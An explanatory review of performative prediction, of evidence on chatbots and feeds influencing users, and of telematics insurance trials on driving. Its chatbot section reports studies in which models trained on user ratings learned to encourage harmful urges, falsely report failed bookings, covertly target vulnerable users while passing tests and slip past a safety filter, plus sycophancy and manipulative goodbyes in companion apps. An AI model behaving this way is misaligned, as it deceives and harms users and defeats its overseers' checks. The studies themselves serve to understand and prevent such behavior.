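Standard machine learning judges a model on data from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead give each model, with parameters θ, its own distribution D(θ), which describes the data that would appear if a company put that model to use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

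PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The model with the lowest performative risk is the performative optimum. Companies rarely look for it directly. They collect data while one model is running, fit the best model to those data, switch to it and repeat. If this process converges, it reaches a stable point, which is a model that does at least as well as any other on the data produced by its own use. Formally, θ* is stable if it minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z is drawn from D(θ*).

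A version of their coin-flipping example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a group of users clicks on political stories 70% of the time when a platform forecasts 50%. Each point the forecast rises above 50% adds a quarter of a point to the click rate, because the platform displays politics more prominently. If the platform forecasts 70%, users click 75% of the time. If it then retrains and forecasts 75%, they click 76.25% of the time. After more rounds, the forecast and the click rate both settle at about 76.7%.

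| Forecast | Actual click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% (stable point) | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% (optimum) | 80% | 0.170 |

The platform gets its lowest error by forecasting 90%, which is ten points too high. The exaggeration pushes users toward politics and makes them more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A company that only retrains would stop at 76.7%, since it would find no better forecast in its data, but one that experimented with different forecasts could find 90%.

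Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, describes this as two ways to predict well, learning and steering. A model's performative risk equals its error under present conditions plus the change in error caused by using it. For the steered driver, that is 100 + (4 − 100) = 4.

### Why a stable forecast can be a bad one

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data it produces never give a reason to change the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable points lie close to the optimum under certain conditions, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this guarantee can be too loose to mean anything. They constructed a problem in which the only stable point is the worst model available. With one choice of constants, the performative risk is −0.25θ², so a θ further from zero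 is better. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and keeps getting worse as it approaches the stable point at zero.

Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a learning algorithm can efficiently find calibrated forecasts even when the forecasts affect the outcomes, but that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in what people do. Suppose every forecast fulfils itself exactly. A forecaster who gives everyone a 50% chance is then perfectly calibrated but has the largest possible squared error, 0.25. Forecasting 100% for everyone would reduce the error to zero.

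Predictions with low error can still be bad for the people concerned. If a bank predicts that borrowers will default and charges them high interest rates that cause them to default, its model may be both stable and accurate.

### How likely is any of this?

A company can gain from steering people only if it can change their behavior. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its users' data through the actions available to it. The paper proves that, under some smoothness conditions, a firm's maximum gain from steering is proportional to this power. In its model of a market, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can personalise its decisions, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, though few large platforms have such a close rival.

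Shmueli and Tafti's paper analyses an incentive, and they say they do not set out to offer new evidence. There appears to be no documented case of a firm steering people to make its forecasts look better. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. *Making Predictions Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a post by the training company Statistics.com, points out that the systems are proprietary, so outsiders would not know.

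Later experiments show that people can make a forecaster look more accurate by changing their behavior. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if a supposed AI had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the player would take both. There was no real AI, and each player faced the same prediction in every round. Overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because players changed their choices.

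Much of the rise in accuracy has a simpler explanation than the self-fulfilling prophecy Naito and Shirado describe. Accuracy improved among players whose "AI" always predicted that they would take both boxes. These players kept finding Box B empty, so they could have learned to take both boxes for the sure dollar without believing in the AI.

Another experiment by Naito and Shirado avoids this problem because people chose only once, before they learned the result. When people were told that an AI had predicted their choice, 42% to 45% gave up the sure dollar, compared with 15% when a random process had filled the box. Believing that an AI had predicted their choice was enough to change what people did, though no company was trying to make the predictions come true.

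## What have recommenders and chatbots been found to do?

A system can have an incentive to influence people without doing so. The evidence on what systems do comes from experiments that train chatbots on simulated users, from products that went wrong after release, and from studies of people. A training experiment can show that a chatbot learns to influence users, but only simulated ones. An incident shows how a real product behaved, but there is usually no comparison group. An experiment on people can show that a chatbot or a feed changed them. But the researchers have often told the chatbot how to behave, so the result doesn't show that training would produce the same behavior.

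### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs-ups

Chatbots run on large language models, which learn to continue text and then get further training, often on people's ratings of their answers. Companies have traditionally paid raters to provide these. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if the ratings came from users instead. Users' ratings are free, but the chatbot is then talking to the person who will score it, so it can adapt to that person's weaknesses.

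The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by a second language model, which also rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot to give more answers like those in the top group and fewer like those in the bottom, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations covered four tasks, with about 128,000 different openings between them.

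| Task | What the simulated user does | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft, and wants support for it | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Report a successful booking, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, then decides | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
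| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, and also in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times the size of the Llama model. It didn't require a long optimisation horizon, since the conversations had only one or two scored steps. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the behavior didn't get much worse.

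Only the advice task clearly rewards the chatbot for changing what the user does. The researchers set up the simulation so that users who take the harmful action enjoy it, and these users then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In the therapy and politics tasks, the chatbot mostly gives people the approval they came for, and in the booking task it takes advantage of what they can't see. Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from lasting changes to a person's preferences.

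### Two users in a hundred

Most people who ask for help with a gambling habit would probably not reward a chatbot for telling them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy task with two groups of users. The chatbot received background notes that described some users as gullible or dependent on it and others as independent. Only the first group rated harmful encouragement highly.

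Even when gullible users made up just 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the notes did not call anyone gullible, so it could identify these users from other cues.

This makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues also ran public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them when the chatbot shouldn't), and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model.

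The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. For the second safeguard, before each round of training, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was best across the tasks. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter removed many of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned from the remaining borderline ones to produce harmful answers. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to ask users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather, which the filter often missed.

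The experiment shows a learned behavior, but it doesn't show any change in real people. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harm, and the booking tool failed every time. Real users also rate only a few answers, and less consistently than the simulated ones. The experiment doesn't measure how many people would reward a chatbot for bad advice. But a small minority was enough for the chatbot to learn the behavior, so a company can't rely on such people being rare.

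Some evidence from real raters appeared at about the same time, in an experiment by Wen and others that Williams and colleagues cite. Training on human ratings made language models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Five months later, a similar problem reached the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

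The release began on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off, but the company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead largely because the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The test had a comparison group, which most evidence from real products lacks. But it measured users' approval through thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had also trained the model on approval, with thumbs-ups as part of the reward.

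OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new thumbs-up signal and changes to the chatbot's memory, had each looked useful separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from OpenAI a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company for never promising to stop using thumbs-ups as a reward.

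The episode is good evidence that training can make a real product more sycophantic, and that users' approval can help it pass its checks. It does not show whether users changed in lasting ways, because the update was out for less than a week and OpenAI published no figures on what people believed or did because of it.

### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

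In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people with the endorsing chatbot ended up 1.04 points more convinced that they had been right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts.

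People also rated the endorsing chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would reward the behavior that made people less willing to apologise.

This is a real change in people's judgments, but the researchers measured it right after the conversation. It also isn't clear which chatbot caused it, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison. They left one out because they found that people often took neutral answers as agreement. If, to use invented numbers, endorsement raised people's confidence by 0.3 points and disapproval lowered it by 0.7, the gap would be one point, but most of it would come from the chatbot that wasn't sycophantic.

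In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none, and followed them for three weeks. A second pass of the model removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical support could do harm.

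Only one of the four main outcomes they named in advance clearly changed. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. There was no detectable difference in how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, or how favorably they compared themselves with the average person.

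The title of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper refers partly to a secondary result. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, but they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers had labeled satisfaction an exploratory measure in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main outcomes.

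They also ran a separate test with 1,099 people. In a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than the neutral one did. This suggests that the disapproving chatbot may have caused part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. The two teams asked different questions, though, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

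The evidence on what people like is more consistent. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Chatbots can also change people's beliefs when someone instructs them to. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that the researchers had given it a harmful aim. Warnings about its tactics reduced the shift in people's beliefs toward that aim by 78%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at changing people's beliefs in experiments. These results don't show whether chatbots learn to change people's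 beliefs without being instructed to.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many earn more when people use them longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

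On five of the apps, the researchers classed 374 of the 1,000 replies as emotionally manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some role-played physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

The pattern fits a commercial incentive, since all five apps sold premium features and Flourish did not. But the audit can't show what caused the replies. The companies may have trained or instructed their models to keep people talking, or the models may have learned to imitate clingy characters from fiction in their training data.

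De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot they had built and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell from the chatbot, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When the chatbot instead said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Four other tactics, including making people feel guilty and pretending to hold them back, kept them for between 42 and 63 seconds.

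Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after other tactics. Enjoyment was mostly not why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. The tactics kept people writing for a minute or so but apparently didn't change their wish to leave.

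In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. As with clickbait, these tactics would raise a system's score if it were measured on each session, but might lower it if it were measured over a year of use.

### A week of real conversations

People in these experiments talked to chatbots because a researcher had paid them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a Claude model read the conversations and rate each one's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe.

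About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, the chatbot agreed with the user that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. About 720 conversations, or 0.048% of the total, showed signs that the user's beliefs had actually been distorted, such as the user acting on a false belief.

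These figures don't measure influence as a difference from the do-nothing baseline. For example, someone who believes spies are following them may have believed it for years before opening the app. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" as a match for "moderate".

Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer and then supplies the reward when a company trains a chatbot. Its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes scored the answer with more potential for distortion higher.

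This partly fills a gap in the 2024 training experiment, where the researchers had to invent users who reward harm. Some real users seem to reward it too, although people who rate conversations may not be typical. Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had changed or the mix of people giving ratings had.

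### Turning a feed's ranking off and on

Russell's original worry was about social media feeds, and researchers have run large field experiments on these. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), they report that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but they found no significant effect on the users' political polarisation.

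That is a serious null result, but these people had already been using the ranked feed, many of them for years. Three months without it might not reverse any changes it had caused.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their views on several political issues became more conservative. People who switched the other way did not become comparably less conservative. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching to the chronological feed. Neither switch had a significant effect on hostility toward the other party.

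This is some of the best evidence that a recommender can change people in a way that lasts after its recommendations stop. It also explains how turning a feed's ranking off could have little effect even if turning it on had a large one. But it doesn't confirm Russell's account of why feeds would change people. The algorithm may have shown conservative posts simply because existing users clicked on them. To support Russell, researchers would have to show that users clicked more, or more predictably, because their opinions had changed.

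In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder X users' feeds for ten days so that they saw more or fewer hostile political posts. Seeing fewer made people about two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The posts in a feed can therefore affect how people feel, at least for a while, but the researchers chose this ranking themselves, and no algorithm learned it.

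### What researchers have rarely measured

None of these chatbot experiments measured whether the effects last after people stop using the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues questioned people within minutes, and Ibrahim and colleagues stopped measuring when the three weeks ended. A rough test would be to take the chatbot away and ask the same questions some months later.

Studies of longer use can again be skewed by who chooses to use a product heavily. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot for four weeks but let them choose how much to use it. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots heavily, and only an experiment that also randomised the amount of use could separate these explanations.

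Small effects also take large experiments to detect. The difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found was about 0.2 standard deviations. A study needs roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 40,000 per group for one a tenth as large. University researchers can rarely recruit that many people. A company with hundreds of millions of users easily could, and even a tiny average effect would matter at that scale.

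Products also change faster than researchers can study them. Bengio and colleagues describe this as part of an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which have to decide whether to act before the evidence is available. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

There is least evidence about outcomes that neither the system nor a questionnaire scores. Cheng and colleagues came close to measuring one when they asked people to write to the other person in a conflict. About 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault when the chatbot had disapproved, compared with 50% when it had been sycophantic. But the researchers did not follow up to see whether anyone repaired a relationship, and chatbot companies don't have records of such outcomes the way insurers have records of crashes.

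## Does monitoring change how people drive?

If monitoring makes people drive more safely, they should make fewer claims while the insurer records their driving than they would have made otherwise. This comparison is difficult because nobody can see how the same person would have driven in the same months without the device.

### Claims during and after monitoring

Jin and Vasserman had claims data for more than a million drivers in 22 US states. The data covered the first six months, when most of the monitored drivers had the device, and later periods.

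Jin and Vasserman use a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in monitored drivers' claims when monitoring ended and subtract the change among unmonitored drivers over the same stage of their policies. Comparing the two groups, or comparing monitored drivers' claims before and after monitoring ended, would not be enough alone. Monitored drivers may make fewer claims than other drivers because they were safer to begin with. If they make more claims once the device is gone, the cause could be something that affects everyone, such as a bad winter.

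In its simplest form, before any adjustment for the kinds of driver in each group, their estimate works out like this:

| Claims per 1,000 drivers in six months | First six months | Next two six-month periods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers monitored in the first six months | 32 | 39 | +7 |
| Unmonitored drivers | 45 | 44 | −1 |

After monitoring ended, claims among the monitored drivers rose from 32 to 39 per 1,000 drivers. If these drivers had followed the same trend as the others, their claims would have fallen to 31, so the end of monitoring was associated with 8 extra claims per 1,000 drivers.

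The equation behind the table is

claims = α + τm + ωp + θmp,

where m is 1 for monitored drivers and 0 for others, and p is 1 for the periods after monitoring and 0 for the first period. Here α is 0.045, the claims per unmonitored driver at the start. The gap between the groups while monitoring was running is τ, or −0.013. The general trend, ω, is −0.001. The last term, θ, applies only to monitored drivers after monitoring, and its value of 0.008 is the effect that the researchers are looking for.

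When they also account for the date, the level of cover and everything the insurer uses to set prices, θ rises slightly to 0.009, which means claims were 23% lower during the monitored period than afterwards. But the average driver completed only 142 days of monitoring, about 78% of six months. If the device had been in the car for all six months, the expected reduction would be 23% divided by 0.78, or roughly 29.5%. This assumes that every monitored day has the same effect, but a second calculation, based on differences in how long people were monitored, gives nearly the same answer.

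In two versions of their abstract, Jin and Vasserman describe these drivers as 30% safer while monitored. They have no claims from before the drivers became customers, so their whole estimate comes from the rise in risk after monitoring stopped. An insurer can't count on the 30% improvement continuing after it takes the device back, because the estimate measures only the improvement that disappeared when monitoring ended.

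For the same reason, the method misses any improvement that lasts. The monitored drivers made 32 claims per 1,000 during the programme and 39 afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that they would have made 44 without it. Monitoring would have prevented 12 claims per 1,000 while it ran and 5 in each later period. Leaving aside the small general trend, difference-in-differences would find only the 7 that came back after monitoring ended. The other 5 would make it look as if these drivers had always been a little safer.

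The researchers checked whether claims in the two groups would have diverged without monitoring. They repeated the comparison between later periods, when neither group had devices in their cars, and found no difference in how claims changed. In a smaller set of drivers whom they could follow for three years, the extra reduction also appeared only in the monitored period. That pattern is hard to explain by monitored drivers ageing differently from the rest.

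It's less certain that fewer claims meant fewer crashes. Someone who dents another car while trying to earn a discount might pay the owner in cash and never tell the insurer. Jin and Vasserman reduce this problem by counting liability claims, which involve another person who wants to be paid. In a later paper, *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention* (2023), Jin is more sceptical of this approach and suggests that claims may reflect how readily people use their insurance more than how often they have accidents.

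The claims data also can't show whether the beeps and reminders, the discount, or being recorded caused the difference. Jin and Vasserman say they cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of being watched. Randomised trials can separate at least some of these effects.

### Two thousand customers and their phones

In *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024) studied 2,020 Progressive customers who already had the Snapshot app. The typical driver held their phone for 216 seconds per hour of driving. The trial ran for seven weeks in 2019, when phone use didn't yet affect these customers' insurance prices, so the only financial incentive to reduce it came from the researchers.

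Researchers randomly assigned each driver to one of six groups. Some got a weekly message comparing their phone use with that of similar drivers. Some could earn money. Those in the best tenth got the full amount, anyone else who did better than the median got half, and the rest got nothing.

| Weekly comparison | Reward | Fall in handheld phone use, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
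| No | None (control group) | – |
| Yes | None | 22 seconds per hour, which could be chance |
| No | Up to $50 at the end | 18 seconds per hour, which could be chance |
| Yes | Up to $50 at the end | 38 seconds per hour (14.5%) |
| Yes | Up to $7.15 a week, framed as a loss | 56 seconds per hour (21.2%) |
| Yes | Up to $14.29 a week, framed as a loss | 42 seconds per hour (16.0%) |

Delgado and colleagues conclude that neither the comparison alone nor the delayed reward alone changed how people behaved. But each may have worked a little, in a trial too small to detect it. The two separate effects, 22 and 18 seconds, add up to 40, almost exactly the effect of the combination. The researchers had planned for a fall of 72 seconds, more than any group managed.

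The loss-framed rewards rely on a finding from behavioral economics that people try harder to avoid losing something than to gain the same amount. Drivers in these groups were told to expect a payment every week, but warned they would get it only if they kept their phone use low. A running table showed how much they had already lost. The payments also came sooner, and drivers who had done badly could start again each week.

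This package produced the largest fall, but the difference between 56 and 38 seconds could be chance. Even if it's real, loss framing may not be the cause, because the package also included weekly payments and fresh starts. A more useful finding is that doubling the reward did no better, which suggests that the size of the reward matters little beyond some small amount.

The changes were also narrow. None of the five treatments reduced hard braking or hard acceleration, which the messages did not mention. The quarter of drivers who used their phones most did not change, though this finding is from an exploratory analysis of small groups. Delgado and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have thought they couldn't do better than the median. Among the next-heaviest quarter of users, those offered the smaller loss-framed reward cut their use by 157 seconds per hour.

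The app kept recording for about 40 days on average after the messages and payments stopped. By then, the 56-second reduction had shrunk to 10 seconds, and no group differed detectably from the control group.

### A longer trial with a game

Many of the same researchers tried again in 2021, aiming for a lasting change. In *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving*, Ebert, Xiong and colleagues extended the programme to ten weeks and offered drivers hands-free phone use as a substitute for handheld use.

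The 1,653 customers in this trial all lived in states where Progressive now counted handheld phone use in its prices. Their invitation emails said how much someone like them could save, up to about $61 on average. They had been in the Snapshot programme for at least a month but were still holding their phones for about six and a half minutes per hour. The researchers had chosen people with at least two minutes of use, so this isn't an average for all customers. Still, it shows that a discount can leave a lot of behavior unchanged.

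Each of the five groups got everything the previous one did, plus something new:

- information about the dangers of phone use (the control group)
- a free phone mount for the car
- a request to commit to weekly goals, with tips on forming new habits
- a game with points and levels for meeting those goals, and a weekly ranking against up to nine drivers with similar phone use
- prize money, with $5 for each week at the top of the ranking and a share of $2,000 for reaching the highest level.

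The mount alone had no detectable effect, and neither did adding the commitment and the tips. The group with the game and the ranking used their phones 20.5% less than the control group, and the group with prize money used them 27.6% less. *Comparative Effectiveness of Alternative Smartphone-Based Nudges to Reduce Cellphone Use While Driving*, an earlier summary of the trial by Ebert, Xiong and colleagues for the US highway agency, gives smaller reductions of 14.2% and 24.8%, but the same two groups stand out in both. According to the summary, the extra gain from the prizes could be due to chance. The prizes were also cheap, at $15.63 for each of the 128 people who reached the top level.

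Both groups were still holding their phones less when their insurance rating period ended, 25 to 65 days after the messages stopped. But the summary reports that no group's total phone use differed from the control group's, because people had moved from handheld to hands-free use. The researchers intended this and regard hands-free use as less risky, but a driver on a hands-free call is still partly distracted. An insurer that looked only at its handheld score would overestimate how much these drivers had reduced their phone use.

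### Four behaviors at once

Both trials focused on one behavior, but ordinary insurance programmes score several. Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025) imitated a standard programme in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity. They recruited 1,449 drivers through Facebook and Instagram and recorded their driving for six weeks before any feedback, twelve weeks with it and six weeks afterwards.

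The control group had the app but got no feedback and no reward for driving well. A second group received weekly text messages with scores out of 100 for speed, braking, acceleration and "driver focus", which meant staying off the phone. For a third group, the programme picked each driver's lowest score and set a goal slightly above it. If the driver met the goal, the next one was harder. After three failures in a row, the programme moved on to another behavior. A fourth group chose their own behavior and goal. Drivers in the other three groups, unlike the control group, could earn up to $100 for driving safely overall.

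All three drove more safely than the control group, with 11–13% less time speeding, 16–21% fewer hard brakes and 16–25% fewer rapid accelerations. An earlier, smaller trial by Stevenson and others, which Ebert and colleagues cite, found an overall improvement but no detectable change in any single behavior.

Personal goals made no clear difference. This result is relevant to AI because the third group's programme adapted to each driver every week, as a learning system might. But it followed rules that people had written in advance and did not learn from experience which goals worked. The groups may also have been too similar to show a difference, because everyone could see all four scores on a web page.

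Phone use did not fall in any group, probably because of how the scores were calculated. At the start, drivers held their phones for 6.3% of their driving time and sped for only 4.0%, yet the average driver scored 93 for focus and 71 for speed. Few people worked on their focus score, which looked fine. In the group with assigned goals, the programme made phone use the first target for just 4% of drivers.

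The exit survey, which about 95% of the drivers completed, is consistent with these results. Only 24% of those who got feedback said they had tried to improve their focus in the first week, compared with 41% to 47% for each of the other behaviors. When asked what had helped, 67% rated the chance to earn money as very or extremely helpful, compared with 54% for the weekly feedback. But although these groups drove better, they earned only $2.67 more on average than the control group would have earned with its own scores. They may have been trying to earn the $100 in the offer without knowing how little their improvement was worth.

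People's accounts of their own improvement also deserve some caution. About half of the control group agreed that the programme had helped them drive more safely, even though the group had received no feedback and its overall score had not changed.

During the six weeks after the feedback stopped, all three groups still scored about three points higher than the control group on overall safety. Some differences in single behaviors were no longer statistically significant, but most of these had not shrunk much. For example, the group with standard feedback had 7.5 hard brakes per 100 miles, compared with 9.2 in the control group.

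### An insurance cut and a text message

Jin's 2023 study used phone sensors to detect when drivers working for a ride-hailing company were holding their phones. Over more than 10 million trips, holding the phone was associated with more accidents, even among trips by the same driver. Jin then asked whether drivers hold their phones less when an accident would cost them more.

The company insured the drivers itself, and in several states it cut the coverage for their own medical bills from up to $250,000 to the legal minimum, which in some states was nothing. The cut raised a driver's expected loss by more than a dollar per trip in the three states where it mattered most. Jin compared each affected state with a combination of unaffected states that had followed the same trend before the cut, and found no detectable change in phone use, even in those three states.

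The result for rain was similar. Jin estimates that rain makes a given amount of phone use about 39% more dangerous, yet drivers reduced their phone use by less than 1% when it rained.

A text message worked much better. One afternoon in January 2020, the company sent it to 467 drivers who were among the heaviest phone users and had already drawn complaints from passengers. It began, "Our app shows you may be holding your phone while driving", and warned that passengers' reports of unsafe driving could lead to suspension. The drivers' phone use fell by a third in the first 24 hours, compared with similar drivers who got no message. The reduction averaged 21% over the first week and about 15% over the next three weeks.

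Jin concludes that drivers mostly don't think about the risk, and that the message worked by drawing attention to it. Two results support this. The threat of suspension covered all unsafe driving, but harsh acceleration did not change. Phone use also fell when drivers were alone on their way to pick someone up, with no passenger to complain.

However, being watched could account for part of the second result, and so could a general fear of losing the job. Drivers learned from the message that the app could detect them holding their phones, which is true with or without a passenger, so they may reasonably have put the phone away on every trip. Jin also entered the trial in a public registry only in 2024 (Jin, 2024, *Text-Message Intervention to Reduce Handheld Phone Use Among Drivers*), so the entry is no evidence that the four-week result was the one Jin had planned to test.

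The insurance result is also limited to a change in the cost of an unlikely event. Drivers learned of the change by email the night before. Their premiums did not depend on phone use, so the result does not show that drivers ignore prices in general. Jin recommends putting a price directly on phone use, which this study did not try.

### Money, attention and being watched

A difference in feedback and pricing may explain why these results differ from Jin and Vasserman's. Ride drivers ignored a dollar per trip, while insurance customers apparently became much safer for an average discount of about $27 every six months. But the customers also had a device that beeped whenever they braked too hard, so they noticed the behavior as it happened and could connect it to a price, which the insurance cut did not let drivers do.

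Money seems to matter somewhat. Cevolini and colleagues describe an experiment in which young drivers sped less only while they were being paid. But Delgado and colleagues got no more improvement from doubling the reward, and drivers in the AAA Foundation trial changed how they drove for an average gain of less than three dollars. A reward may work partly by giving people a reason to look at their score.

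The best-supported explanation is that drivers change the behavior their attention is drawn to, because the same pattern appears in separate experiments. Drivers who got messages about their phones put them down but braked as hard as before. Drivers who got four scores improved the three that looked bad. What people are able to change may also explain some of the pattern. Ebert and colleagues cite earlier research in which insurance customers braked less hard but did not drive fewer miles, perhaps because they still had to get to work.

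The effect of comparing drivers with other people is harder to judge. In the 2019 trial, the weekly comparison may have had a small effect by itself, but that could be chance. In the 2021 trial, the ranking came together with the game, so either could have been responsible for the effect. Ranking also has a weakness as a safety measure, since somebody has to come last however well everyone drives.

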